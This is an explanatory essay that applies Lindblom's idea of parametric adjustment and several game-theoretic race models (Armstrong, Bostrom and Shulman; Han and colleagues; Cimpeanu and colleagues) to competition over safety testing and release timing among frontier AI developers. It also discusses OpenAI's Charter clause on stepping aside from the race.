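# Parametric Adjustment and Competitive Racing Among Frontier AI Developers

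## What parametric adjustment is and when it works (1965 to 1994)

Parametric adjustment is a way for separate decision-makers to coordinate without a central coordinator. Each one takes as given what the others have done and will probably do next, then makes the decision that suits it best. It does not negotiate or choose its move to make others react. The name comes from Charles Lindblom (1917–2018), an economist and political scientist at Yale, who set out the idea in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), a book about how agencies, committees and interest groups make policy when nobody is in charge overall.

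The description seems to fit much of what happens among frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one of them launches a model, another may bring its own launch forward. If one shortens its safety tests, the others have to decide whether they can keep running longer tests without falling behind. These reactions can settle into an outcome that every company can accept. They can also become a race to the bottom, in which each company reduces its safety effort because the others have, until all are worse off than if none had.

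Lindblom was optimistic about uncoordinated reaction. Three decades later, in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, Scharpf and Mohr (1994) restated his claims in game-theoretic terms, tested them in a computer simulation, and reached much more doubtful conclusions. None of them was writing about AI, but their disagreement helps show what separates the harmless cases from the harmful ones.

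### Lindblom's case for coordination without a coordinator

Lindblom started from the premise that people can take in only so much information. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) pointed out that the United States federal budget filled a 2,000-page document, with many thousands more pages of committee hearings behind it. He doubted that any person or committee could make the comparisons that a full overview would require. Dividing the work among subcommittees eases this problem but doesn't remove it, because the parts still depend on one another and each subcommittee develops its own goals.

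Economists at the time complained that Congress had no formal machinery for matching revenue to spending. Lindblom replied that Congress did this informally, and that informal methods are often better. Anyone claiming that a central coordinator would improve matters would have to show what the existing process gets wrong, not just that it looks untidy.

Lindblom generalized this in his 1965 book. He wrote that people can coordinate without a coordinator, a dominant common purpose or rules that fully prescribe how they deal with each other, and he called this partisan mutual adjustment. Wikisum's *Lindblom*, an old set of graduate students' notes on the book, gives the example of pedestrians passing one another on the right although nobody tells them to.

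Lindblom set a modest standard for success. He counts a set of decisions as coordinated if the decision makers have adjusted them so that the harm one decision does to the others is "to a degree and in some frequency" avoided, reduced, counterbalanced or outweighed. An outcome could meet that standard and still fall well short of the best available. Scharpf and Mohr apply a stricter test, the Kaldor criterion from economics, under which a measure is worth taking whenever its total expected benefits exceed the harm it does, whoever bears that harm. Lindblom and his critics disagree partly because they use different standards.

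### The definition, clause by clause

Lindblom listed twelve methods of partisan mutual adjustment, and parametric adjustment is about the simplest of them. He described it using two decision-makers, X and Y. On page 37 of the book, in a passage that Scharpf and Mohr quote, X "adjusts his decision to Y's decisions already made and to Y's expected decisions". X does not seek "to induce a response from Y", at least not "as a recognized condition of making his own decision effective". Nor does X let the choice "be influenced by any consideration of the consequences of his decision for Y".

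In Lindblom's parametric adjustment, X treats Y's decisions as parameters, meaning fixed numbers, when making its own. X does not ask how Y will respond to the move X is considering, although players in ordinary game theory are expected to do so. X may use forecasts as well as history. For example, a company that expects a rival's launch in the spring and plans around it is adjusting parametrically, as long as it treats the launch as something its own choices won't change.

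Under the clause about inducing a response, Y may still respond, and X may even expect it, as long as X's decision makes sense without the response. A lab that publishes a testing policy in the hope that its rivals will copy it is no longer adjusting parametrically, even if a second lab that does not care who reads its policy publishes the same one. The two labs differ only in purpose, which an outsider can rarely observe, so it is hard to say how far real companies behave parametrically.

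The last clause means that X decides without weighing the consequences for Y, which does not make X malicious. Economists call a harm or benefit that a decision brings to someone other than the decider an externality. An actor who adjusts parametrically ignores both harmful and beneficial externalities.

In deferential adjustment, unlike parametric adjustment, X takes care not to damage Y's interests as Y sees them. X still does not try to induce a response. Scharpf had found something close to this in the German federal bureaucracy, where ministries designed their proposals so that no other ministry had grounds to object, because the cabinet was unwilling to act on an unresolved quarrel. Deferential adjustment protects everyone from loss but makes change very hard. Scharpf and Mohr calculate that if the actors' interests are unrelated, a proposal that attracts one of two actors has an even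 chance of suiting the other. With n actors, the chance that nobody objects falls to 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or one in sixteen for five actors.

Negotiation drops the clause about responses. The parties talk, trade, compensate one another and bind themselves to an agreement. Lindblom put it in a separate class, manipulated adjustment, along with prior decision, in which one party moves first so that the others have to adapt to what it has done. Prior decision is easy to confuse with parametric adjustment from the outside, because neither involves negotiation. If a developer releases a product early, outsiders can't tell from the press release whether it did so because the product was ready or to make everyone else build around it.

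Lindblom argued that repetition could produce good results even when actors neither look ahead nor consider their effects on others. Each decision becomes a fact for the next decision-maker, so a quick series of decisions creates "a rapid succession of 'pasts'" to which later decisions can adapt. Actors can therefore rely on hindsight where more demanding theories require foresight. Lindblom conceded that the result could be chaos, but said it could also be "a kind of process of successive approximation", and that participants could switch to another method of adjustment if one failed.

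### Two labs and their testing weeks

An invented example shows both what is right in this and what is missing. Two labs, A and B, each decide how many weeks to test a new model before releasing it. Write tᵢ for the weeks that one lab chooses and tⱼ for the weeks its rival chooses. The lab's payoff is

−½(tᵢ − 1 − ½tⱼ)² + 2tⱼ

The squared term is a penalty for missing a target testing time. The target is one week, which the lab would want even if its rival did no testing, plus half the rival's testing time, because a slower rival leaves more time. The other term, 2tⱼ, is what the lab gains from its rival's testing, perhaps because an accident at either lab would turn the public against both. The lab cannot set tⱼ, so this term has no effect on its choice. Each lab's testing also benefits the other, but a lab that adjusts parametrically never takes this externality into account.

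An actor's best response is the choice that serves it best when the others' choices stay fixed. Here it is the number of weeks that makes the penalty zero, tᵢ = 1 + ½tⱼ. Suppose both labs start at ten weeks and take turns adjusting. A's best response to ten is six, and B's best response to six is four. A then moves to three and B to 2.5, and both approach two weeks, where neither has a reason to change because the best response to two is two. A set of choices in which each is a best response to the others is called a Nash equilibrium, and no actor can gain by changing only its own choice.

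So far, this process closely matches Lindblom's successive approximation. Neither lab plans ahead or knows the other's payoffs, and each reaction halves the remaining distance to the resting point. But both labs earn less at that resting point. Each earns 4 at two weeks, compared with 12 at ten weeks, where their combined payoff is as high as possible.

No one makes a mistake on the way down. When A alone drops from ten weeks to six, its payoff rises from 12 to 20, while B's falls from 12 to −6. B repairs the damage by going to four weeks, which brings it back to 12 and pushes A down to 3.5. A responds in turn. If the labs could choose only between ten weeks and six, the payoffs would be these, with A's first in each cell:

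| | B tests ten weeks | B tests six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests ten weeks** | 12, 12 | −6, 20 |
| **A tests six weeks** | 20, −6 | 10, 10 |

Each lab does better choosing six weeks whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both choose six than if they both choose ten. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

### Where the process fails and where it works

Scharpf and Mohr grant that Lindblom asked very little of his actors, who need to know only the current state of affairs, their own options, and whether a change leaves them better off. But they object that such a process is not guaranteed to end or to produce a good outcome.

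Parametric adjustment may never settle. A finite game is guaranteed to have an equilibrium only if players can randomise among their options. Lindblom's actors take definite decisions, so there may be no equilibrium. If one company wants to launch in the same month as its rival, to spoil the publicity, and the rival wants a month to itself, one of them will always have a reason to move. Even where an equilibrium exists, actors who start from a particular status quo and adjust one step at a time may never come near it. They then keep adjusting without settling, presumably with bad consequences for everyone.

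Parametric adjustment may also settle on a poor outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, the sequence of moves leads to the tragedy of the commons, which leaves all parties worse off than when they started. Scharpf's example is wage bargaining, where fragmented, competing unions each push for a raise in response to what the others have won, and together they produce an inflationary spiral. Perfect foresight would not prevent this, since each union would still gain by defecting. In milder cases, the process can still lock in an arrangement that is tolerable at each step but inferior to others that no single step can reach. The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example.

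Scharpf and Mohr think, however, that parametric adjustment is sometimes as good as any other method or better. In a game of pure coordination, everyone wants the same thing and only needs to know which of several equally acceptable options the others will pick. Moving in sequence solves this because later players can see what the first one chose. In the Battle of the Sexes, all players would rather coordinate than not but disagree about what to coordinate on. If they choose simultaneously, they may fail to coordinate, and if they negotiate, they may argue at length over who gets their way. If they move in turn, the first chooses her favourite and the rest follow, since the alternative is no coordination at all. Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both dread a collision, probably works similarly.

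Their evidence from practice is Philipp Genschel's study of the committees that set international telecommunications standards. The committees' fields and memberships overlapped, so everyone knew how much one standard affected another. The committees did not try to merge or draw up common solutions. Whichever committee had got furthest wrote its own standard, and the others took it into account in their later work. The resulting patchwork of standards was highly coordinated.

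Prior decision is also useful here. Scharpf and Mohr note that moving first is an advantage in a game with several equilibria. It makes no difference when there is exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies, and it is a handicap in some games that have none.

The telecommunications committees and the two labs all look after themselves, but one actor's reaction can happen to help or hurt the actor who moved before it. A committee that adapts to a standard already in force helps whoever wrote it, since a standard is worth more when others fit in with it. When lab B adapts to lab A's shorter tests, it leaves A worse off.

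### How often reaction comes to rest

These examples don't show how common the good and bad cases are. To find out, Scharpf and Mohr built a simulation without choosing the type of game in advance. Each player has a few options, and the program assigns each player a random payoff between 0 and 100 for every combination of options. They made every choice affect every player, creating what they called a "horror world of total interdependence", because they reasoned that a method that copes there will cope more easily where players are less interdependent.

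Play starts from one combination, the status quo. The player with the most to gain from switching alone moves first, assuming that the others will stay put. Then whoever has the most to gain from the new position moves. A run ends when it reaches a Nash equilibrium. It also ends when it returns to an earlier combination with the same player due to move, because the same moves would then repeat forever. In that case, the program gives every player the status quo payoffs, which the two researchers admit is arbitrary.

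Scharpf and Mohr walk through a small game with four players and two options each. The players begin with 20, 69, 46 and 18 points. The first player switches and rises to 97, which takes 40 points from the second and 18 from the fourth. The second player now has the most to gain and switches too. That raises the second to 76, the third to 99 and the fourth to 38, but takes 24 points from the first. After that, no player can gain by switching alone, and the total of 286 points is the highest of all sixteen combinations. The process Lindblom described ends well here, but Scharpf and Mohr warn that this game is not representative.

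The larger runs support them. With two options each, two players reached an equilibrium in 90 of 100 runs. That number fell to 70 with three players, 55 with four, 34 with five, 11 with eight and 6 with twelve. Adding options also made equilibrium less common. In a separate series, six players reached it in 24 of 100 runs with two options each, and in 4 with five options each.

Of 60 runs with three players and three options, 28 ended in an equilibrium. The total payoff was higher than at the start in 23 of those and lower in 5. This does not imply that reaction generally does more good than harm, because the payoffs were random. With random payoffs, a player's move helps bystanders about as often as it hurts them, so the side effects roughly cancel and the mover's own gain remains. In the testing game, the side effects of a cut are all in the same direction, so they do not cancel.

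Scharpf and Mohr tested coalitions in games with eight players and three options. Coalition members pooled their options and chose what was best for them jointly, while the coalition and the outsiders responded to each other through parametric adjustment. A coalition makes an equilibrium more likely because it reduces the number of independent players. But most runs still reached no equilibrium as long as more than four or five independent players remained, and average gains stayed modest until the coalition was large. The outsiders' countermoves undid part of the members' gains.

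Results improved a great deal when the coalition had to compensate any outsider it left worse off than before. Coalitions of two or three of the eight players then reached between two thirds and three quarters of the best attainable total. This depends on a rule that protects each actor's existing position, which the players do not create themselves during the game. Lindblom's general optimism holds under such a rule, but the improvement is not due to parametric adjustment alone.

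Later mathematics helps to show how much of the failure comes from the process and how much from the games. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) studies players who, as in the simulation, respond one at a time to the others' latest choices. Only about 63 per cent of large random games have an equilibrium in definite choices, so in the rest no process can reach one. With more than two players, the chance of reaching an equilibrium depends heavily on the order of moves. If players take turns in a fixed rotation, that chance falls towards zero as the game grows, because play gets stuck in loops. If the next player is chosen at random, play eventually breaks out of these loops and nearly always reaches an equilibrium where one exists. Heinrich and colleagues can cite a proof of the random-order result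 only for games with two options per player, but their simulations suggest that it also holds for games with more.

In the 1994 simulation, which used neither order, the player with the most to gain moved next. That rule is still as predictable as a rotation, because the same player always moves next from a given position. The figure of 6 in 100 for twelve players therefore probably overstates the trouble actors would have if they moved at irregular times, as companies mostly do.

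In another class of games, called potential games, a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own payoff, so play cannot loop. Heinrich and colleagues note that the order of moves hardly affects whether play in these games settles. The testing game is a potential game. Its labs would arrive at two weeks whatever order they moved in, even though they would not like that outcome.

Two further reservations about Lindblom's optimism matter for any comparison with a race. First, the simulated players care only about their own payoffs. Scharpf and Mohr call this self-interest "an extremely optimistic assumption", because real actors may want to be ahead of a rival, or even to see the rival lose, and so count the rival's loss as a gain. Second, Lindblom himself became somewhat more cautious. In 1979 he suggested that mutual adjustment might serve best for secondary issues, and that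 grand ones called for broader and more speculative thinking about possible futures.

### Slope and starting point

Whether the two labs could end up somewhere better depends mostly on the reaction rule, and above all on its slope, which is the number of weeks by which a lab changes its own testing when its rival changes by one week. With tᵢ = 1 + ½tⱼ the slope is one half, so each lab copies half of any cut or increase its rival makes, and where the labs start does not affect where they finish. Labs that began with no testing would climb to one week, then 1.5, then 1.75, and finish at the same two weeks as labs that began at ten.

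Suppose instead that the target in the payoff is 9 − ½tⱼ. A lab now tests more when its rival tests less, perhaps because cautious customers switch to it. If both labs start at ten weeks, A moves to four, B responds with seven, A moves to 5.5, B moves to 6.25, and they eventually settle at six. If one lab then cuts two weeks, the other adds one, which makes up half of the cut. Economists call actions strategic substitutes when they offset each other like this, and strategic complements when they reinforce each other, as in the original version. The externality remains, since each lab earns 12 at six weeks and could earn nearly 12.9 if both agreed on just under seven, but the loss from not agreeing is now small.

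Now let the target be 1.5tⱼ − 2, with testing limited to between zero and twelve weeks. The slope is above one, so each lab responds to a change in the other's testing time with a larger change of its own. Four weeks each is an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Labs that start at three weeks go to 2.5, 1.75, 0.625 and then zero, where each has a payoff of −2. Labs that start at five go to 5.5, 6.25 and 7.375, and reach the twelve-week cap three moves later, where each has a payoff of 16. The upward run is a race to the top, in which one actor's higher standard leads others to raise theirs. Under the same rule, the direction of the race depends only on how long the labs were testing when they began to react.

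The slope also affects what an outside push could achieve. Under the last rule, a single event that moved both labs from three weeks to five would completely change the final outcome, without any later enforcement. Under the original rule, with its slope of one half, the same event's effect would fade within a few moves, and keeping the labs above two weeks would take a lasting measure such as a standing minimum. Even a minimum for one lab would help, because if A had to test for at least six weeks, B's best response would be four.

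No frontier developer publishes its reaction rule, and formal models of AI races have to derive one from assumptions about what the racers want. Outsiders can observe only the developers' moves. Developers react to one another in their release timing, in how closely they match the capabilities a rival has just shown, and in how much effort they put into safety. There is no reason to expect the same reaction slope in all three.

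## The first models of an AI race (2013 to 2020)

The first models of an AI race had a template in economics, the patent race, which Glenn Loury modelled in 1979 and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980. In a patent race, firms spend money on research, and whoever succeeds first takes most or all of the reward. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, expect an AI race to look similar. They note that patent races encourage innovation but make firms duplicate one another's work. Dasgupta and Stiglitz argued that a monopolist will try to outspend its rivals to avoid sharing its market.

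In a patent race, competitors spend money to move faster, and the loser loses its investment but isn't harmed by the winner's carelessness. In models of an AI race, the winner's carelessness can also harm the losers, and teams can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known early model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

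The winner's safety level, s, is also the probability that its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − s, the AI causes a disaster that ruins everyone. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk because their systems are never used.

A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e, which ranges from 0 to 1, enmity. At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team can have high enmity without hating its rivals. For example, a company that cares only about its own survival has an enmity of 1 if it would go bankrupt whether a rival succeeded or a disaster occurred.

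The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is enough to decide the race if capabilities differ by a few tenths but rarely changes the winner if they range from 0 to 20.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose first that all teams know one another's capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and let the leader choose safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up must drop to just below s − Δ, and that is also about what winning is then worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

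s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in first place, s = min(1, Δ/e), which is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. At enmity 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 per cent. At enmity 0.3 or below, the leader can take complete precautions.

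Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium directly, but they suggest that teams might reach it by repeatedly cutting safety a little in response to each other, which is parametric adjustment. Suppose the lead is 0.3, enmity is 1, both teams start with full precautions, and safety levels move in hundredths. The runner-up goes ahead by dropping to 0.69. The leader regains first place at 0.98, the runner-up drops to 0.67, and the leader goes to 0.96. Each team matches its rival's last cut in full, which makes the reaction slope one, and then cuts slightly further to get in front. They stop when the runner-up reaches 0.01 and the leader 0.30, because the runner-up has too little left to cut to get back in front.

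The race leaves the order of the teams unchanged. The leader's payoff falls from 1 to 0.3, while the runner-up's is 0 at both the start and the end. At enmity 0.5 the cuts follow the same path, but the runner-up gives up when the leader's payoff has fallen from 1 to about 0.6 and its own from 0.5 to about 0.3.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare this public case with two others. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But it also runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety.

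In the private case, each team knows only its own capability x. Its equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
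|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when no team knows any of the capability scores. A team that can't tell whether the race is close has no particular reason to act as if it is. When every team can see all the scores, a leader with a narrow lead has to cut safety precautions to stay ahead.

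Public knowledge can be more or less dangerous than private knowledge, depending on the model's parameters. When each team knows only its own capability, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak. A weak team can win only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. When all capabilities are public, a winner is dangerous if the runner-up is close behind. But in the last row, where enmity is low and capabilities hardly matter, public knowledge is safer.

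Adding teams raises the risk in both the public case and the case of complete ignorance, but can lower it in the private case. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 resembled the first case, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Companies that publish benchmark results with every release are closer to the public case, although their unreleased models remain hidden from rivals. Secrecy isn't an easy remedy because, as the three researchers point out, it can hinder the trust that teams need to reach any agreement.

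Enmity looks like a more promising target, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how developers could lower it by contract. Under a windfall clause, each developer promises to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. This makes winning worth less, and it makes losing less bad if the loser values the causes that receive the money. Suppose that teams pledge half the prize and regard a donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then acts like an enmity of 0.625. A leader who is 0.3 ahead raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48, and its own payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.38 even after the donation. The runner-up gains too. To ensure that no developer is bound alone, Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor joins. Such a contract goes well beyond parametric adjustment, and it works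 only if the winner, which may by then be very powerful, keeps its promise.

### A race with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that runs for W rounds, whereas teams in the Oxford model choose only once. In each round, a team plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and moves the team forward at speed 1, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed s (here s means speed, not safety). Teams share a small income b each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes a large prize B, which is split if teams finish together.

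A team that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability pᵣ, and a team that plays it half the time runs half that risk. In each round, others may also find out about a team's unsafe work, and the team then earns no income for that round.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which follows how strategies spread through a population. Each team occasionally compares its results with another team's and copies that team's strategy with a probability that rises with the difference in payoff. Occasionally a team tries a strategy at random. Teams don't work out best responses, so the model demands even less of them than Lindblom did. The strategies are always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means playing SAFE first and then copying the rival's move from the previous round.

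When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. In Han and colleagues' main example, the prize is 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 per round, compared with an income of 4. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60 per cent risk, and we leave out the small income, the payoffs per round as a fraction of B/W are as follows, with A's first:

| | B always safe | B always unsafe |
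|---|---|---|
| **A always safe** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.6 |
| **A always unsafe** | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Two safe teams split the prize. Two unsafe teams also split it but finish sooner, which would give each of them 0.75 if there were no risk. The 60 per cent chance of losing everything reduces each team's expected payoff to 0.3. An unsafe team with a safe rival takes the whole prize and has an expected payoff of 0.6. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the previous section's testing game.

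In general, all teams do better with safety if 1 > s(1 − pᵣ), which means the risk pᵣ must exceed 1 − 1/s. Han and colleagues determine which strategy spreads by comparing what each earns against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals. Safety earns more only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though all teams would do better with safety, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. If skipping precautions tripled the speed, the range would run from 0.67 to 0.89.

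Conditional safety does not help in a short race, because one round's head start is enough for the unsafe team to finish first. It works well in many repeated games, where players can punish a cheat later. With five teams, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94 because a single reckless team can beat the rest.

When the risk is below 0.33, enforcing safety leaves the teams worse off. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe teams earn 0.6 each, but they would earn 0.5 each if a regulator made them both work safely.

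In very long races, teams can instead be too cautious. The distant prize hardly counts, so teams care about income in each round, and they have time to punish one another. With an income of 4, a safety cost of 1 and no monitoring, teams would collectively do better by taking any risk below 0.5, but conditionally safe play tends to win out at any risk above 0.25. Between those two values, Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking.

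These last two conclusions need a good deal of caution. "Social welfare" in this model is the average payoff of the developers. In the basic version, an unsafe team loses its own winnings in a disaster, and nobody else is harmed. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster takes some or all of a safe rival's earnings, and found that the thresholds for short races did not change. But a safe team that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose, so this result is not very reassuring. Neither version includes customers or bystanders. If they bear part of the damage, the risk at which safety becomes worth enforcing must be lower than 0.33, and a regulator guided by the developers' payoffs would intervene too rarely.

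Modeling teams as imitators also obscures how companies that respond directly to one another can get stuck being unsafe. At a risk of 0.9, well inside the range where safe play spreads, a team with a safe rival earns 0.5 by being safe and 0.15 by being unsafe. If its rival is unsafe, it earns nothing by being safe and 0.075 by being unsafe. Both all-safe and all-unsafe are therefore equilibria, and developers who start out unsafe and only adjust to each other will stay unsafe. Han and colleagues' teams leave the unsafe equilibrium because some of them experiment and others copy the successful ones, but two companies that watch only each other may never see a successful example.

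### Unequal positions

In the models described so far, every team competes with every other on the same terms. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues placed up to about a thousand simulated teams in networks, where each team races against and copies only its neighbours. The results hardly changed on a regular grid, where each team has four neighbours, but they changed a lot in networks where a few teams have many links and most have only a few. In these uneven networks, safe play survived in short races at levels of risk where it had previously died out, although some need for regulation remained.

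Hubs compete in many races at once, so a hub whose strategy does well earns a large total payoff, and many neighbours copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's payoff by its number of neighbours, most of the improvement disappeared. The benefit comes from teams having unequal payoffs as well as unequal numbers of connections.

They then forced some teams to always play safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In short races with a moderate risk, forcing the hubs to play safe sharply reduced unsafe play among the other teams. In long races, a single permanently safe team at the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make everybody safe, even where the teams would have earned more by taking risks.

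For frontier AI, this suggests that a rule for the few most influential companies could achieve much of what a rule for all companies would. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and each watches all the others, so they resemble the fully connected case more than a network of a thousand. The finding may apply better to the many smaller companies that follow the leaders' practices.

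### Assumptions kept and dropped

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that they had simplified a great deal. In their model, all teams feel the same enmity, know the exact consequences of each safety level, and reach equilibrium without any process of adjustment. Han and colleagues added such a process, and Cimpeanu and colleagues dropped the assumption that teams have equal positions. Bova and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the winner keeps everything. Later modellers let teams change speed during the race, and in 2026 researchers had people play a game derived from Han's.

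The assumption that the race has a finish line is harder to defend. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead and never reach a final prize. A developer that comes second in one round of such a race can come first in the next, so losing a round is less catastrophic than it is at enmity 1. Companies remain under pressure to trade safety for speed as long as the leaders are close together. A company that gets far ahead has less reason to make that trade, and Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that perpetual races tend to end in such a monopoly.

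Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always an advantage. Late entrants can learn from the leader's research and see what customers want, and some economists think these benefits often outweigh a head start. If that is true of AI, a race to the bottom is less likely. Askell and colleagues therefore say they are analyzing pessimistic scenarios in which being first is at least a moderate advantage.

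All of these models also treat safety as something that slows a team down. Some safety work makes a product more useful, and a company would do it even if it cared only about speed. The trade-off applies to safety work beyond that point, such as an extra week of testing that customers wouldn't notice.

### What makes cooperation more likely

Many industries reward speed without ruining safety. Askell and colleagues give pharmaceuticals as an example, and credit regulation, liability and customers who punish bad products. Together these raise the "bottom" to a level that most people accept. The researchers thought all three were weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Regulators have a similar problem, and companies can move to another country. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, which may be far less than the damage from a catastrophe.

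They then list five things that make cooperation more likely. Cooperating here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else. Four correspond to payoffs in the table for Han's race. Cooperation is more likely if the gains from being safe together are large (0.5 in the table), if a safe company loses little when its rival cheats (it gets 0), if cheating brings little advantage (0.6), and if mutual cheating is bad for everyone (0.3).

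The fifth is trust, and its value depends on the other four. In the table, trust makes no difference, because a company does better by being unsafe even if its rival is certain to be safe. But at a risk of 0.7, a company should be safe if it is at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will be, and at a risk of 0.9 it needs to be only 18 per cent sure. Askell and colleagues allow for such cases by defining a collective action problem in terms of what companies expect others to do, whereas the usual definition requires that cheating be the better choice whatever others do.

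Based on this list, they suggest that developers could correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those who meet higher standards. Oversight gives a company reason to trust a rival without relying on the rival's word. But it may also reveal how close the race is, which is information that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous. An inspector who could confirm a rival's precautions without revealing its capabilities would avoid most of this problem.

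### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI had already made a more drastic offer in its Charter, which dates to April 2018 (Willison, 2026). If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and case-by-case agreements would set out the details.

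A company that adjusts parametrically would respond to a rival's lead by speeding up or cutting safety. OpenAI promised instead to step aside, for the sake of a better outcome for everyone. In a two-team version of the Oxford model, such a promise by the runner-up would remove all the pressure on the leader, who could then be completely safe. With more teams, the leader would still face pressure from the third team. If that team is 0.5 behind the leader and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when the runner-up steps aside.

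The wording also left a lot to OpenAI's judgement, including whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed. A leader that had cut its precautions to stay ahead might not qualify, although it would be the one under the most pressure.

OpenAI continued to rely on the clause for some years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company cited it, alongside a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles without the clause. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before going further. He promises to be open about when and why the principles change, but does not explain why the promise to step aside is missing.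 Euronews pointed out the omission at the time in *OpenAI just changed its principals heres whats changing* (2026).

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by that clause. Collaborating for a period is in any case a much weaker commitment than giving up the race to help a competitor win.

In 2018 OpenAI offered to drop out of the race under certain conditions. By late 2026 it was arguing, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that developers must keep competing while they work out common standards. These would limit how far AI may get ahead of people and require proof of adequate safeguards at each new level of capability. The stated aim is that more cautious developers should not be put at a disadvantage.

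## Release timing and capability matching after ChatGPT (2022 to mid-2026)

Release dates are the easiest of a developer's moves to observe, but they are weak evidence of motive. If one lab launches a model on a Tuesday and its rival launches on the Thursday, the rival may have reacted to the first launch, hoped to launch first, or chosen the date months earlier. Reporters usually favour one of the first two explanations, and companies seldom explain their timing.

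### Restraint before ChatGPT

By 2022 at least two companies had chatbots they had not released to the public. Google had shown its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 but kept it away from ordinary users. Its executives were publicly cautious about adding new AI features, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022). Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT* points out that a chatbot could hurt Google's advertising business, presumably because people who get a direct answer look at fewer search results. As long as nobody else offered a chatbot, caution and commercial interest both favored waiting, so Google's restraint is weak evidence of how much it cared about safety.

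In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic also wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

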